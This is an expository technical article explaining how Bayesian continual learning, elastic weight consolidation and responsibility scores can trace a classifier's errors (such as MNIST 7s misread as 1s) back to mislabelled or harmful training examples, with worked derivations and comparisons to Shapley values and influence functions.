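# Tracing a model's failures to the training examples responsible, using Bayesian continual learning

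## Bayesian updating and learning in sequence

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples. When it keeps getting one kind of input wrong, the cause may be the model's design, the training process, or the examples themselves. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for cases where the examples are at fault. The method treats the observed failures as new data, updates the trained model on them, then identifies the training examples that the updated model fits worse than before. The update step comes from continual learning, which adds new knowledge to a trained model while trying to keep the old.

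Tanno and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 3,000 pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after randomly swapping some labels between similar-looking classes such as 1 and 7. The test errors were concentrated in the classes with swapped labels. Suppose an engineer has only the trained classifier, its training data and some 7s that it misclassifies as 1s. Those 7s, with their correct labels, form the failure set, F. The engineer's task is to find which of the 3,000 training images caused the failures in F.

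The direct way to find out is to remove an image, retrain, and check whether the model gets the 7s right. Testing the images one at a time would take 3,000 retrainings, and testing every possible group would take 2 to the power 3,000. Even a single retraining is hard to interpret, because a network trained from a different random start can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the missing image. The engineer would rather use the existing model to estimate what training without that image would have produced. In principle, probability theory has a rule for doing this.

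### Bayes' rule, one batch at a time

Write θ for the model's parameters (in a neural network, its weights) and D for the training data, a set of N inputs x with labels y. The likelihood, p(D|θ), is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the labels in D. If the examples are independent given θ, the likelihood is a product with one factor p(y|x,θ) per example, and its negative logarithm is the loss that ordinary training minimises. The prior, p(θ), is the plausibility of each parameter setting before any data came in. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability distribution over the parameters given the data:

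p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

To classify a new input x\*, a Bayesian model does not settle on one value of θ. It averages the predictions of all of them, each weighted by its posterior probability, and the result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y\*|x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\*|x\*, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

For a misread 7, this distribution puts too little probability on the label 7.

Suppose a second batch of data, B, arrives later. The posterior after D now takes the place of the prior:

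p(θ|D, B) = p(B|θ) p(θ|D) / p(B|D)

Nothing else about D enters the formula, so someone who kept the exact posterior could throw the training data away and still update correctly.

The denominator is p(B|D), the probability of the new batch given the old one. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, pointed out that a well-known paper had written p(B) instead. The two differ because each batch carries information about θ, and therefore about the other batch. The error doesn't affect model fitting, because neither quantity depends on θ. It would matter for tracing failures, where the quantity to watch is the probability of the failure set given the training data.

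*On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution for estimating an unknown average from noisy readings, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. Each reading adds to the precision (one over the variance), and the posterior mean is a precision-weighted average of the prior mean and the readings, whatever order they came in. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the readings are 3, 3 and −2, the posterior has precision 4 and mean (0 + 3 + 3 − 2)/4 = 1.

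### The same rule in reverse

The −2 looks out of place. To find what the posterior would have been without it, there is no need to start again from the prior. Let C be any subset of the training data and D∖C the rest. Independence given θ means that p(D|θ) = p(D∖C|θ) p(C|θ), so dividing the posterior by the likelihood of C takes C back out:

p(θ|D∖C) ∝ p(θ|D) / p(C|θ)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the total probability 1". In the example, removing the reading of −2 lowers the precision from 4 to 3 and moves the mean to (4 × 1 + 2)/3 = 2. Fitting the two 3s from scratch gives the same answer.

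Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, give this rule with its constant, p(C|D∖C), and note that the rule is easy to apply when the prior is conjugate, meaning that the prior and posterior belong to the same family of distributions, as the Gaussians do here. But the posteriors of neural networks have no closed form, so any division has to start from an approximation. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) states that a better starting posterior should give a better deletion, because its procedure removes the information in C while keeping the result close to that posterior.

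### Catastrophic forgetting

An ordinary network has only one trained setting of θ, not a posterior. If training continues on B alone, the weights move to values that give low loss on B, and the network loses skills that depended on the old values. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) demonstrated this forgetting with a series of tasks made from MNIST. Each task applied its own fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image, so all the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. Under plain training, accuracy on the first task dropped once training moved to the second, and kept dropping. Penalizing changes to all weights equally slowed the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly, because the penalty held back weights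 that the first task hardly used.

Forgetting would make failures harder to trace. If an update on misread 7s also erases what the network had learned about 4s and 8s, the network fits training images of every kind worse than before, and the change in fit no longer singles out the images that conflict with the failures. The update therefore has to approximate p(θ|D,F), the posterior given both the training data D and the failures F.

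### From a Gaussian to elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which fits new data while penalising changes to the parameters that mattered for the old data. Huszár gives a cleaner derivation from the Laplace approximation, a much older technique that replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters.

Call the trained parameters θ̂ and assume that they sit at a peak of the log posterior. The slope at a peak is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion leaves only a constant and a curved term:

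log p(θ|D) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(θ|D) at θ̂. The right-hand side is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and precision H. Where H is large, the posterior is narrow and the data constrain the parameters tightly.

For a network with a million weights, H has a million million entries. EWC gets round this with the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the likelihood responds to each parameter. (Most papers write it F; J avoids a clash with the failure set.) To compute it, take an input from the old data, draw a label from the model's own predictions, and differentiate the log-probability of that label with respect to each weight. The diagonal entry Jᵢ is the average of the squared derivative for weight i:

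Jᵢ = average over x and over y drawn from p(y|x,θ̂) of (∂ log p(y|x,θ)/∂θᵢ)², taken at θ̂

A large Jᵢ means that a small nudge to weight i would change the predictions a lot. The calculation needs only first derivatives, which training software already supplies. Near a solution that fits the data well, N times the Fisher information approximates the curvature of the negative log-likelihood. A Gaussian prior with precision λ on every weight adds λ to each diagonal entry of H. EWC drops the off-diagonal entries, which describe how weights act together, and the approximate log posterior becomes a sum over single weights. Put into Bayes' rule as the prior for B, it gives the quantity that the updated parameters should maximise:

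log p(B|θ) − ½ Σᵢ (N Jᵢ + λ)(θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)²

The first term rewards a good fit to the new data. The second penalizes moving weights away from their old values, with a stronger penalty for weights that mattered more for fitting the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues leave out the prior term and replace N with a constant that they tune by trial and error. Tracing failures uses this objective with the failures as B, and reversing the sign of the first term gives a version that can delete examples from the model.

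On the shuffled digits, EWC let the network learn the second task without losing the first. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), which reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC sharply reduces forgetting, though networks learned new tasks slightly less well. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) split ten-class datasets into five two-class tasks and trained on them one after another. The EWC penalty raised average final accuracy from 85.4% to 99.1% on MNIST, and from 69.5% to 84.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

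### What the approximation gives up

Under some regularity conditions, the Laplace approximation becomes exact with unlimited data. Huszár notes that with finite data it tends to be narrower than the true posterior. Dropping the off-diagonal entries also discards the interactions between weights. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) uses a more structured matrix that keeps some of them. Huszár's main objection is that the original EWC counts early data twice when it adds a separate penalty for every past task. This happens only from the third dataset onwards, so the objection doesn't apply when the training data is followed by a single batch of failures.

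How J is computed matters, particularly when some labels are wrong. Many implementations, including the one Tanno and colleagues specify, use the empirical Fisher, which takes the label recorded in the training data instead of one drawn from the model. In a classifier that turns raw output scores into probabilities with softmax, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the recorded label's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. The empirical Fisher squares this derivative, so an image fitted with p = 0.99 enters with a factor of 0.01², or 0.0001. A mislabelled image whose recorded label gets only p = 0.05 enters with 0.95², or about 0.9, roughly nine thousand times as much. With labels drawn from the model, the factor is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for the first image and 0.0475 for the second, a ratio of about five.

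*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) traces much of EWC's disappointing performance to the near-zero weight it gives examples that the model classifies correctly with confidence. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that the effect is general. The empirical Fisher weights each old example by the size of its loss gradient, so corrupted examples with a high loss dominate the penalty. Removing that weighting raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on one image benchmark (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). In a training set with swapped 1s and 7s, the penalty may therefore most strongly preserve the model's response to the swapped images, unless the network has memorised those images and fits them well too.

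It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On the split CIFAR-10 test, van de Ven got 84.9% accuracy with the exact diagonal and 83.3% with the empirical version. The standard errors were 0.65 and 0.77, so the gap is suggestive at best. But van de Ven's datasets had no deliberately swapped labels. The best setting of the tuning constant also differed by orders of magnitude between some ways of computing J, so a constant copied from another paper may be badly wrong.

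### Keeping a distribution instead of a point

*Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced a variational method that stores a mean and a variance for every weight. After each batch, the method looks for the distribution of that simple form closest to the old one multiplied by the new likelihood. Each EWC update instead produces a single point, using a Gaussian only as a penalty. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* (Loo, Swaroop and Turner, 2020) recovers a one-penalty form of EWC as a limiting case of the variational method.

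Nguyen and colleagues report better results for the full distribution, with 90% average accuracy against 84% for EWC after ten shuffled-pixel tasks, and 97.0% against 63.1% on split MNIST. The split MNIST gap is weak evidence against EWC, since van de Ven later got about 99% from EWC on the same benchmark with a somewhat larger network. Tuning and implementation probably account for much of the difference.

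A richer approximation does not guarantee a faithful update either. Kessler and colleagues trained a small network with ten hidden units on five simple tasks in sequence. After each task, they sampled the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that researchers regard as the gold standard. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task. The network still forgot earlier tasks, although it classified every test point correctly when trained on all five together. They attribute the forgetting to the fitted mixture, which had lost probability in regions needed for the next task.

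Exact updating can also give poor results if the model is wrong for the data. If the single-average model from earlier is updated on a run of readings around −1 and then an equally long run around +1, its estimate drifts to about 0, which describes neither run. Tracing failures takes only one update, usually on a small batch, so errors have less chance to accumulate than over five or ten tasks. But the weak point in the Monte Carlo experiment was turning one posterior into the next prior, and even a single update requires that step.

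## What makes a training example responsible for a failure

Dividing a posterior by the likelihood of some examples gives the posterior without them. To trace the misread 7s, the engineer also needs a measure of whether the failures would have come out better without those examples. Tanno and colleagues compare the probability of the failure set's correct labels with and without a set C of training examples:

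r(C) = log p(F|D∖C) − log p(F|D)

Call r(C) the responsibility score of C. The term p(F|D) is the probability that the model, given all its training data, assigns to the correct labels of the failures. The term p(F|D∖C) is the same probability for a model that never had C. Both are posterior predictive probabilities. A score of 0 means that C made no difference, and a score of log 2, about 0.69, means that the correct labels would have been twice as probable without C. A training example with a positive score is a responsible example for that failure set. (One line in the paper's appendix prints the sign the wrong way round.)

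We can compute the scores exactly for the averaging model with readings 3, 3 and −2 when the failure set is a single new reading of 3. The full posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.25, so the model predicts new readings with mean 1 and variance 1.25, and the new 3 has a log density of −2.63. Without the −2, the prediction has mean 2 and variance 1.33, and the log density rises to −1.44. The −2 therefore has a score of 1.19, meaning that deleting it more than triples the density. Deleting one of the training 3s instead gives a score of −1.10.

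If F contains several failures, the model multiplies their probabilities under each setting of θ before averaging over θ, so settings that fit all the failures count most. The score depends on the probability of the correct label rather than on whether the prediction is right. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.30 to the score but may leave the prediction wrong, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 in a two-class problem corrects the prediction and adds only 0.20.

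### Four premises

The failures in F should share a cause. Tanno and colleagues assume that the engineer has identified at least one type of failure to fix. If F mixes 7s read as 1s with 1s read as 7s, a training image that hurts one group may help the other, and the two effects partly cancel. In their experiment with swapped labels, however, F was half of all the misclassified test images, regardless of class. The method evidently still works with some mixing, at least when one source of error dominates.

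Three recent tools for diagnosing language models sort failures without examining the training data, so failures that they treat as alike can come from different training examples. *ProbeLLM* (2026) clusters failures on a combined representation of the input and the error, so that groups reflect how the model fails as well as the topic. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups the failures of AI agents by their apparent cause and the action that would correct them, and allows a failure to match several groups or none. *MedQ-Engine* (2026), which deals with models that judge the quality of medical images, counts a failure only if it recurs often enough over repeated runs.

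The engineer must also know the correct labels of the failures. Suppose an annotator mistakes a 1 for a 7 and adds it to F because the model called it a 1. The score will then be positive for the correctly labelled 1s that led the model to the right answer, and deleting them would make the model worse.

The engineer can remove C by dividing by its likelihood because the examples are assumed to be independent given the parameters. Near-copies violate this assumption. If the training data contains ten almost identical scans of one mislabelled 7, the model treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence and becomes too confident. Deleting one scan leaves nine, so each scan may get a small score even if together they caused most of the failure. It would be better to score all ten as one set. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) makes no assumption about how the data are distributed,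 and its method can value a whole group of examples as one unit.

Finally, the cause of the failure has to be in the data. Tanno and colleagues put "bad local optima and model biases" outside their scope. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) lists bugs in the learning algorithm, badly chosen features and wrong settings as other common causes. The formula produces scores even when one of these is the cause, so some example always ranks highest. For instance, the single-average model ends up near 0 when half its readings are around −1 and half around +1. If the failure set consists of readings of +1, the readings around −1 get positive scores, even though they are accurate and the failures occur because the model cannot represent two groups. Poor optimisation is easier to detect, because the engineer can retrain on the same data from several random starts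 and see whether the failures persist.

Missing data is a harder case. If no training image shows a 7 with a bar through its stem, the model may fail on barred 7s, and deleting images cannot supply one. Database researchers have faced the same problem. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010) traces an answer to the rows that produced it, but explains a missing answer by the rows that someone would have to insert. The responsibility score has no equivalent of inserting an example.

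### Defective, similar and influential examples

A defective training example is not necessarily responsible for any of a model's failures. When Tanno and colleagues corrupted roughly 12% of the training images with random noise, deleting all the noisy images did little to reduce the failures.

Conversely, an example can be harmful even when nothing looks wrong with it. Ghorbani and Zou trained a gender classifier on face photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people, then valued each photograph by its effect on accuracy on a balanced test set. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man. They don't report wrong labels or poor image quality in these photographs, and over-representation is the more likely explanation. Removing the photographs with negative values and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5%, though the experiment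 doesn't show how much of the gain came from the removal.

The same paper valued patient records from 22 British health centres as training data for predicting colon cancer. The records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this was because age, the strongest predictor in the whole population, did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham (p = 0.14). That is weak evidence, since a test on a single centre's patients can easily miss a real difference. Even if they are right, the Nottingham records could have a negative value without containing any errors.

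A training example can resemble the failures without being responsible for them. In the experiment with swapped labels, the images with the highest scores were mislabelled members of the affected classes, while those with the lowest scores were correctly labelled members of the same classes. A search for training images that resemble the misread 7s would return both kinds, but the engineer would want to delete only the mislabelled ones.

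An example can have a large effect on the model without being responsible for a given failure. In the averaging example, deleting the −2 changes the estimate by the same amount whatever the failure is. The −2 had a score of 1.19 when the failure was a reading of 3. If the failure is a new reading of −2, the score of the training −2 becomes −2.43, and each of the training 3s gets a score of 1.53. The training data and the model are the same in both cases, so calling a reading "responsible" makes sense only if we specify the failures.

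### Splitting the failure set

With 3,000 training images and a few dozen failures, some images will have positive scores because of quirks in those failures. If an engineer deleted these images and tested on the same failures, they would see an improvement that might not extend to other misread 7s. Tanno and colleagues therefore compute scores from the query failures and test the result on held-out failures.

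The query set can be quite small. On the digits with swapped labels, the researchers cut it to 5% of its usual size, about 20 images. Deleting the examples identified by any of the methods they compared still gave higher accuracy on the held-out failures than deleting every image with a swapped label. But at that size, their own method lost more accuracy on the digits the model had originally classified correctly.

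A third test, on those originally correct digits, is necessary because r(C) measures only what happens to F. Deleting every 1 from the training set would give a very high score for 7s misread as 1s. The held-out 7s would improve too, since a model that has never seen the label 1 would rarely predict it. The damage would show only in the results for the 1s in the rest of the test set. Also, if all the failures come from one hospital or one camera, good results on the held-out half are weak evidence about other hospitals or cameras.

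### When any one of the examples would have been enough

A simple counterfactual test, which checks whether deleting a single training example corrects the prediction, fails when the remaining examples are enough to cause the error. Consider a three-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the majority label of the three most similar training images. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a test image of a 7 are all 7s mislabelled as 1s, and every image beyond them is a correctly labelled 7. The vote is 3–0 for 1. If the engineer deletes any one of the mislabelled images, the fourth neighbour joins the vote, which becomes 2–1 for 1, so by this test none of the three is responsible for the error. Deleting any two of them would correct the prediction, with a vote of 2–1 for 7.

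Chakarov and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a classifier that separates vehicles from animals. A faulty script labels all five cars in the training data as animals, and the classifier then calls a test car an animal. Changing the label of any single training image doesn't change this prediction, but changing the labels of several cars at once does.

How badly this affects r(C) depends on the probabilities the classifier reports. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no parameters to average over, so its reported probability can stand in for p(F|D). If it gives the majority label 0.95 and the other label 0.05, each mislabelled image scores 0 and each pair scores log 19, or 2.94. Suppose instead that the probabilities are proportional to the votes, with one extra vote for each label to avoid zeros. The correct label then has probability 1/5 at first, 2/5 after one deletion and 3/5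 after two. A single mislabelled image now scores 0.69 and a pair scores 1.10, so the scores show the partial responsibility of each image, which they did not when the output was near-certain.

Scoring sets deals with the near-certain case, and r(C) applies to sets of any size, but searching just the pairs among 3,000 training images means scoring about 4.5 million sets. The computable form of the score in the next section avoids this search by adding up scores for single examples, so it cannot represent a pair that matters only together. A set's score also doesn't show which members contribute to it. Adding an unrelated 4 to two of the mislabelled 7s leaves the score at 2.94. There is also no single correct pair to find, because any two of the three mislabelled images score equally high.

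### Averaging over subsets

Ghorbani and Zou borrow another solution from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are training examples, and the payoff V(S) is the performance of a model trained on a subset S. For failure tracing, V(S) could be log p(F|S). The value of example i is its average effect when someone adds it to a subset of the others:

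sᵢ = (1/N) Σ over S ⊆ D∖{i} of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / (N−1 choose |S|)

This number is also the average change in V when example i is added, with the examples added in random order. It is negative for a harmful example, whose responsibility score would be positive.

If three correctly labelled 7s lie farther away than the three mislabelled ones, we can let V be 1 when at least two of the three nearest neighbours vote correctly and 0 otherwise. A mislabelled image turns a right answer into a wrong one only if exactly one other mislabelled image and at least two correct images arrived before it. The chance that it is the second mislabelled image to arrive is 1/3, and the chance that at least two correct images came earlier is then 1/2. Each mislabelled image therefore has a value of −1/6 and, by the same reasoning, each correct image has a value of +1/6. These values include the harm that single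 deletions failed to detect, divided equally among the three mislabelled images.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the Shapley formula with three conditions. An example that never changes performance should have zero value, two examples with the same effect on every subset should have equal value, and when performance is the sum of separate measures, an example's value should be the sum of its values under each measure. Only the Shapley formula, up to a constant factor, meets all three.

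In their experiments, they found mislabelled examples early when they inspected the training data from the lowest value upwards. Deleting one example at a time worked reasonably well for a logistic regression on flower photographs, but performed about as well as random inspection for a spam filter and a small neural network. One possible reason is overdetermination. Another is that removing one example out of a thousand or more rarely changes accuracy on a finite test set measurably.

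Computing exact values requires a model for every subset, and even random sampling requires many retrainings. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are an exception. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact recursion that mostly amounts to sorting the training data by distance. Its V is the share of the K votes that go to the correct label. This V gives the same values of ±1/6 in the six-image example. The results depend on the choice of V, and *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) reports that a different V detected mislabelled data better on most datasets.

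The recursion also shows how Shapley values and responsibility scores differ. If 2,997 correctly labelled 7s lie farther away than the three mislabelled ones, every correct image has a value of 1/3,000, from the fourth-nearest neighbour to the farthest. The farthest image gets its value from tiny subsets that contain hardly any closer images, and these are very unlike the engineer's actual training set. The responsibility score r(C) is therefore the more direct measure for choosing what to delete from that set, provided that the engineer scores the right groups.

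Like Shapley values, the score proposed by Chakarov and colleagues averages over alternative training sets, but these differ in their labels rather than in which examples they include. The score estimates how often changing one example's label would change the failed prediction, across many hypothetical labellings of the other examples.

### Whether "cause" is the right word

Philosophers have long known that asking "would it have happened without this?" is too simple a test of causation. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election won 11–0. The result would have been the same without any one vote, so by this test no vote caused it. They instead use a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which a vote is a cause if the result would depend on it after some change to the other votes. A vote's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the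 smallest number of changes needed to make it decisive. In an 11–0 election, five other votes must change, so each winning vote has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 election, none must change, so each winning vote has degree 1.

*From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015) uses a version based on deletion, in which a row in a database is an actual cause of a query result if, once some other rows are deleted, deleting it too would change the result. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2021) describes causes that cannot change the result alone as ones that "need company". Each of the three mislabelled neighbours needs one other deletion before its own changes the result, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. These degrees add up to 1.5, which is consistent with the warning in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that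 they do not behave like probabilities.

A definition that considers deleting several examples together can still assign responsibility to one that played no part in the failure. Chockler and Halpern describe a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers hadn't. Most people would say that Suzy's throw was the cause and Billy's was not. Now suppose that the fourth-nearest neighbour of the test 7 is mislabelled too. Like Billy's rock, it played no part in the outcome, because only three neighbours vote. Yet the deletion-based definition gives all four images the same degree, 1/3, and r(C) also treats them alike. Halpern and Pearl can exclude Billy's throw because their model includes the fact that his rock never hit the bottle. The responsibility score can't make this distinction because it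 compares only training sets and outcomes, without representing how one led to the other.

That is a reasonable way to treat the fourth image for someone who wants to repair the classifier. If the engineer deletes two of the three voters, the fourth image becomes a voter and the error remains. To fix the error, the engineer has to delete three of the four images, and any three will do. Calling the fourth image a "cause" is defensible if the word means something whose removal, perhaps along with others, would change the result. Used this way, the word doesn't describe how training produced the error.

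Relabelling raises a stronger objection to scores based on deletion. Suppose that the images beyond the three mislabelled 7s are all genuine 1s. Deleting the mislabelled images brings in more votes for 1, so the failure remains and their scores are zero. But correcting two of the labels would fix the failure, so the wrong labels plainly contributed to it. A zero score therefore means only that deletion would not help.

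Responsibility in this sense also carries no moral judgement. Chockler and Halpern distinguish it from blame, which depends on what a person knew, and from moral responsibility, which also depends on the person's intentions and alternatives. A high score for a mislabelled 7 is a prediction that the model would do better on the failures without that image, and doesn't imply that the annotator was careless. The engineer can test the prediction by retraining without the image and checking the held-out failures.

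## The responsibility score and how it is derived

Computing r(C) directly from its definition requires a separate posterior for every candidate set C, which is hardly more practical than retraining for each one. Tanno and colleagues avoid this by reversing the comparison. They measure how well the model predicts C before and after it learns from F, so a single update on F is enough for every candidate set.

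### Turning the comparison round

The reversal follows from the definition of conditional probability. Write R for the rest of the training data, D∖C. There are two ways to factor the joint probability of C and F given R:

p(C,F|R) = p(C|R) p(F|R,C) = p(F|R) p(C|R,F)

R and C together make up D, so p(F|R,C) is the same as p(F|D). Rearranging gives

p(F|R) / p(F|D) = p(C|R) / p(C|R,F)

The logarithm of the left-hand side is r(C), which means that

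r(C) = log p(C|R) − log p(C|R,F)

The new expression measures how much the failures lower the probability of the labels in C. This equals the amount by which C lowers the probability of the failures' correct labels, which is what the definition measures. The pointwise mutual information of C and F given R is log [p(C,F|R) / (p(C|R) p(F|R))], which is positive when C and F make each other more likely. The responsibility score is the negative of this quantity. A 7 mislabelled as a 1 and a similar-looking, correctly labelled 7 make each other less likely, so the mislabelled image gets a positive score.

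The averaging model gives a numerical example of the equality. This time, the prior is flat, favouring no value over any other, and the noise has variance 1. The training data are D = {0, 0, 0, 4} and the failure set is F = {0}. The posterior mean is then the average of the readings, 1, and the posterior variance is 1 divided by the number of readings, 0.25. With the 4 included, the model predicts new readings with mean 1 and variance 1.25, and the failure has a log density of −1.431. Without the 4, the predicted mean is 0, the variance is 1.33, and the log density is −1.063. The 4 therefore has a score of +0.368.

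The score can also be calculated in the other direction. A model that has seen only the three 0s assigns a log density of −7.063 to a reading of 4. After the model also learns from the failure, which is a fourth 0, the log density falls to −7.431, again a drop of 0.368. The same calculation for any one of the training 0s gives −0.299, so deleting it would make the failure less probable.

### One update for every subset

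The reversed expression still contains R, which is different for every C. To get rid of it, average 1/p(C|θ) over the full posterior:

∫ [1/p(C|θ)] p(θ|D) dθ = ∫ [1/p(C|θ)] p(R|θ) p(C|θ) p(θ)/p(D) dθ = p(R)/p(D) = 1/p(C|R)

The first step uses Bayes' rule and the assumption that examples are independent given θ. The likelihood of C then cancels. Repeating the calculation with F among the data shows that the average over p(θ|D,F) is 1/p(C|R,F). Writing E for an average over the posterior named after it, we get the form that Tanno and colleagues use:

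r(C) = log E[1/p(C|θ)] under p(θ|D,F) − log E[1/p(C|θ)] under p(θ|D)

Both posteriors are conditioned on C, and dividing by its likelihood removes it. The engineer already has p(θ|D), at least approximately, and for a neural network, a continual-learning method approximates p(θ|D,F). After that, scoring a set requires only the probabilities that the two models assign to its labels.

This formula is exact but hard to use. The usual way to estimate the average is to draw many values of θ from the posterior and average 1/p over them. But 1/p is very large wherever p is small, so a few unusual draws can dominate the result. For the reading of 4, draws from p(θ|D) have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Only 2.3% fall below 0, yet those draws contribute half of the average. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 65% of the quantity being estimated. Reducing the standard error of the 4's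 score to 0.05 would take roughly 200,000 draws from each posterior.

The estimate is worse for larger sets, and in this model its variance is infinite if C contains at least half the readings. The same problem occurs in importance-sampling leave-one-out cross-validation, which averages the same 1/p to estimate how well a model would predict each data point if that point were left out of the training data. The estimates are least reliable for points that the model fits badly, which often include mislabelled examples.

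### The first-order score

Tanno and colleagues replace the unstable average with an approximation. Consider the function

log E[exp(−ε log p(C|θ))]

At ε = 1 this is the logarithm of the average of 1/p, and at ε = 0 it is zero. Its slope at ε = 0 is −E[log p(C|θ)]. A first-order Taylor expansion follows that slope from 0 to 1, replacing log E[1/p(C|θ)] with −E[log p(C|θ)]. Doing this under both posteriors gives the first-order score, which for a single example z is

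r̂(z) = E[log p(z|θ)] under p(θ|D) − E[log p(z|θ)] under p(θ|D,F)

This score is the amount by which the fit to z gets worse when the model learns from its failures. Sample averages of log p are much less noisy than those of 1/p. For the reading of 4, about 1,700 draws from each posterior give the accuracy that took 200,000 with 1/p.

The approximation also removes the need to search over subsets. The log-likelihood of a set is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its members, so r̂(C) is the sum of r̂(z) over the examples in C. The K examples with the highest individual scores therefore form the highest-scoring set of size K, and the highest-scoring set overall consists of every example with a positive score. Each training example needs only one score, so the 3,000 digits need 3,000 scores.

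In the example, learning from the failure moves the posterior mean from 1 to 0.8 and the variance from 0.25 to 0.2. The scores are:

| Training reading | Exact score | First-order score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.368 | +0.595 |
| Each 0 | −0.299 | −0.205 |

The first-order scores have the right signs and order, but the score is 62% too high for the 4 and about a third too small for each 0. The next term in the expansion is half the variance of log p(z|θ) under p(θ|D,F) minus half its variance under p(θ|D). Adding this term would bring the scores to +0.488 for the 4 and −0.272 for each 0.

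A more serious difficulty for neural networks is that both posteriors already reflect training on z. Suppose a network has memorised a mislabelled 7 and gives its recorded label a probability of 0.99, which falls to 0.95 after the update on the failures. The first-order score is log(0.99/0.95), or 0.04. A network that had never seen the image might give the label a very low probability, and the exact score could be much larger. The 1/p formula corrects for this in principle, but only if the posterior covers more than one setting of the weights. When a single setting stands in for the posterior, as in EWC, the average of 1/p is 1/p at that setting, so the two formulas give the same score and neither corrects for memorisation.

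### Why scores for groups don't add up

Suppose the training data contain a second 4, so that D = {0, 0, 0, 4, 4}, and the failure is still a reading of 0. The exact score for deleting one 4 is 0.646. The exact score for deleting both is 1.014, less than the 1.293 we would get by adding the two single scores. The first-order score is 0.659 for each 4 and so 1.318 for the pair, which is 30% too high.

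Exact scores do add up if the engineer recalculates them after each deletion. The first 4 has a score of 0.646. After it is deleted, the remaining data are {0, 0, 0, 4}, and the other 4 has a score of 0.368. The sum is 0.646 + 0.368 = 1.014, which equals the score for deleting both 4s together. However, this requires computing a new posterior after every deletion, which the first-order score was meant to avoid.

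The estimated average behaves in the opposite way. Deleting one 4 lowers it from 1.6 to 1.0, a change of 0.6, but deleting both lowers it by 1.6, more than twice as much. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general rule for linear regression. Removing all c identical copies of an example changes a prediction by c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times as much as removing one copy. Here h is the example's leverage, which is how much the fitted value at that example changes when its own label changes by 1. Each 4 has a leverage of 1/5, so the ratio for two copies is 2.67, which matches 1.6/0.6. As ch approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit. This could happen with the ten near-identical scans from the earlier example.

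Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, where removing either of two examples has a positive effect, but removing both has less effect than removing only one. A ranking based on single deletions would select both.

Most of the evidence on groups of training examples comes from influence functions. An influence function is a first-order estimate of how removing one training example changes a trained model's output, and the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. For the two 4s, the estimate is that removing either one changes the estimated average by 0.48, so removing both changes it by 0.96. The true change from removing both is 1.6.

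Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much such errors matter on real data. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including spam emails, hospital readmissions and MNIST. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups were random, while others shared a feature value, formed a cluster or had a strong predicted effect on a test example. They retrained the model without each group and compared the actual effect with the predicted one. The predicted sizes were often badly wrong, but the predictions ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. They also tested groups that arose naturally, each made up of the sentences one crowdworker wrote for a language dataset, and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.86.

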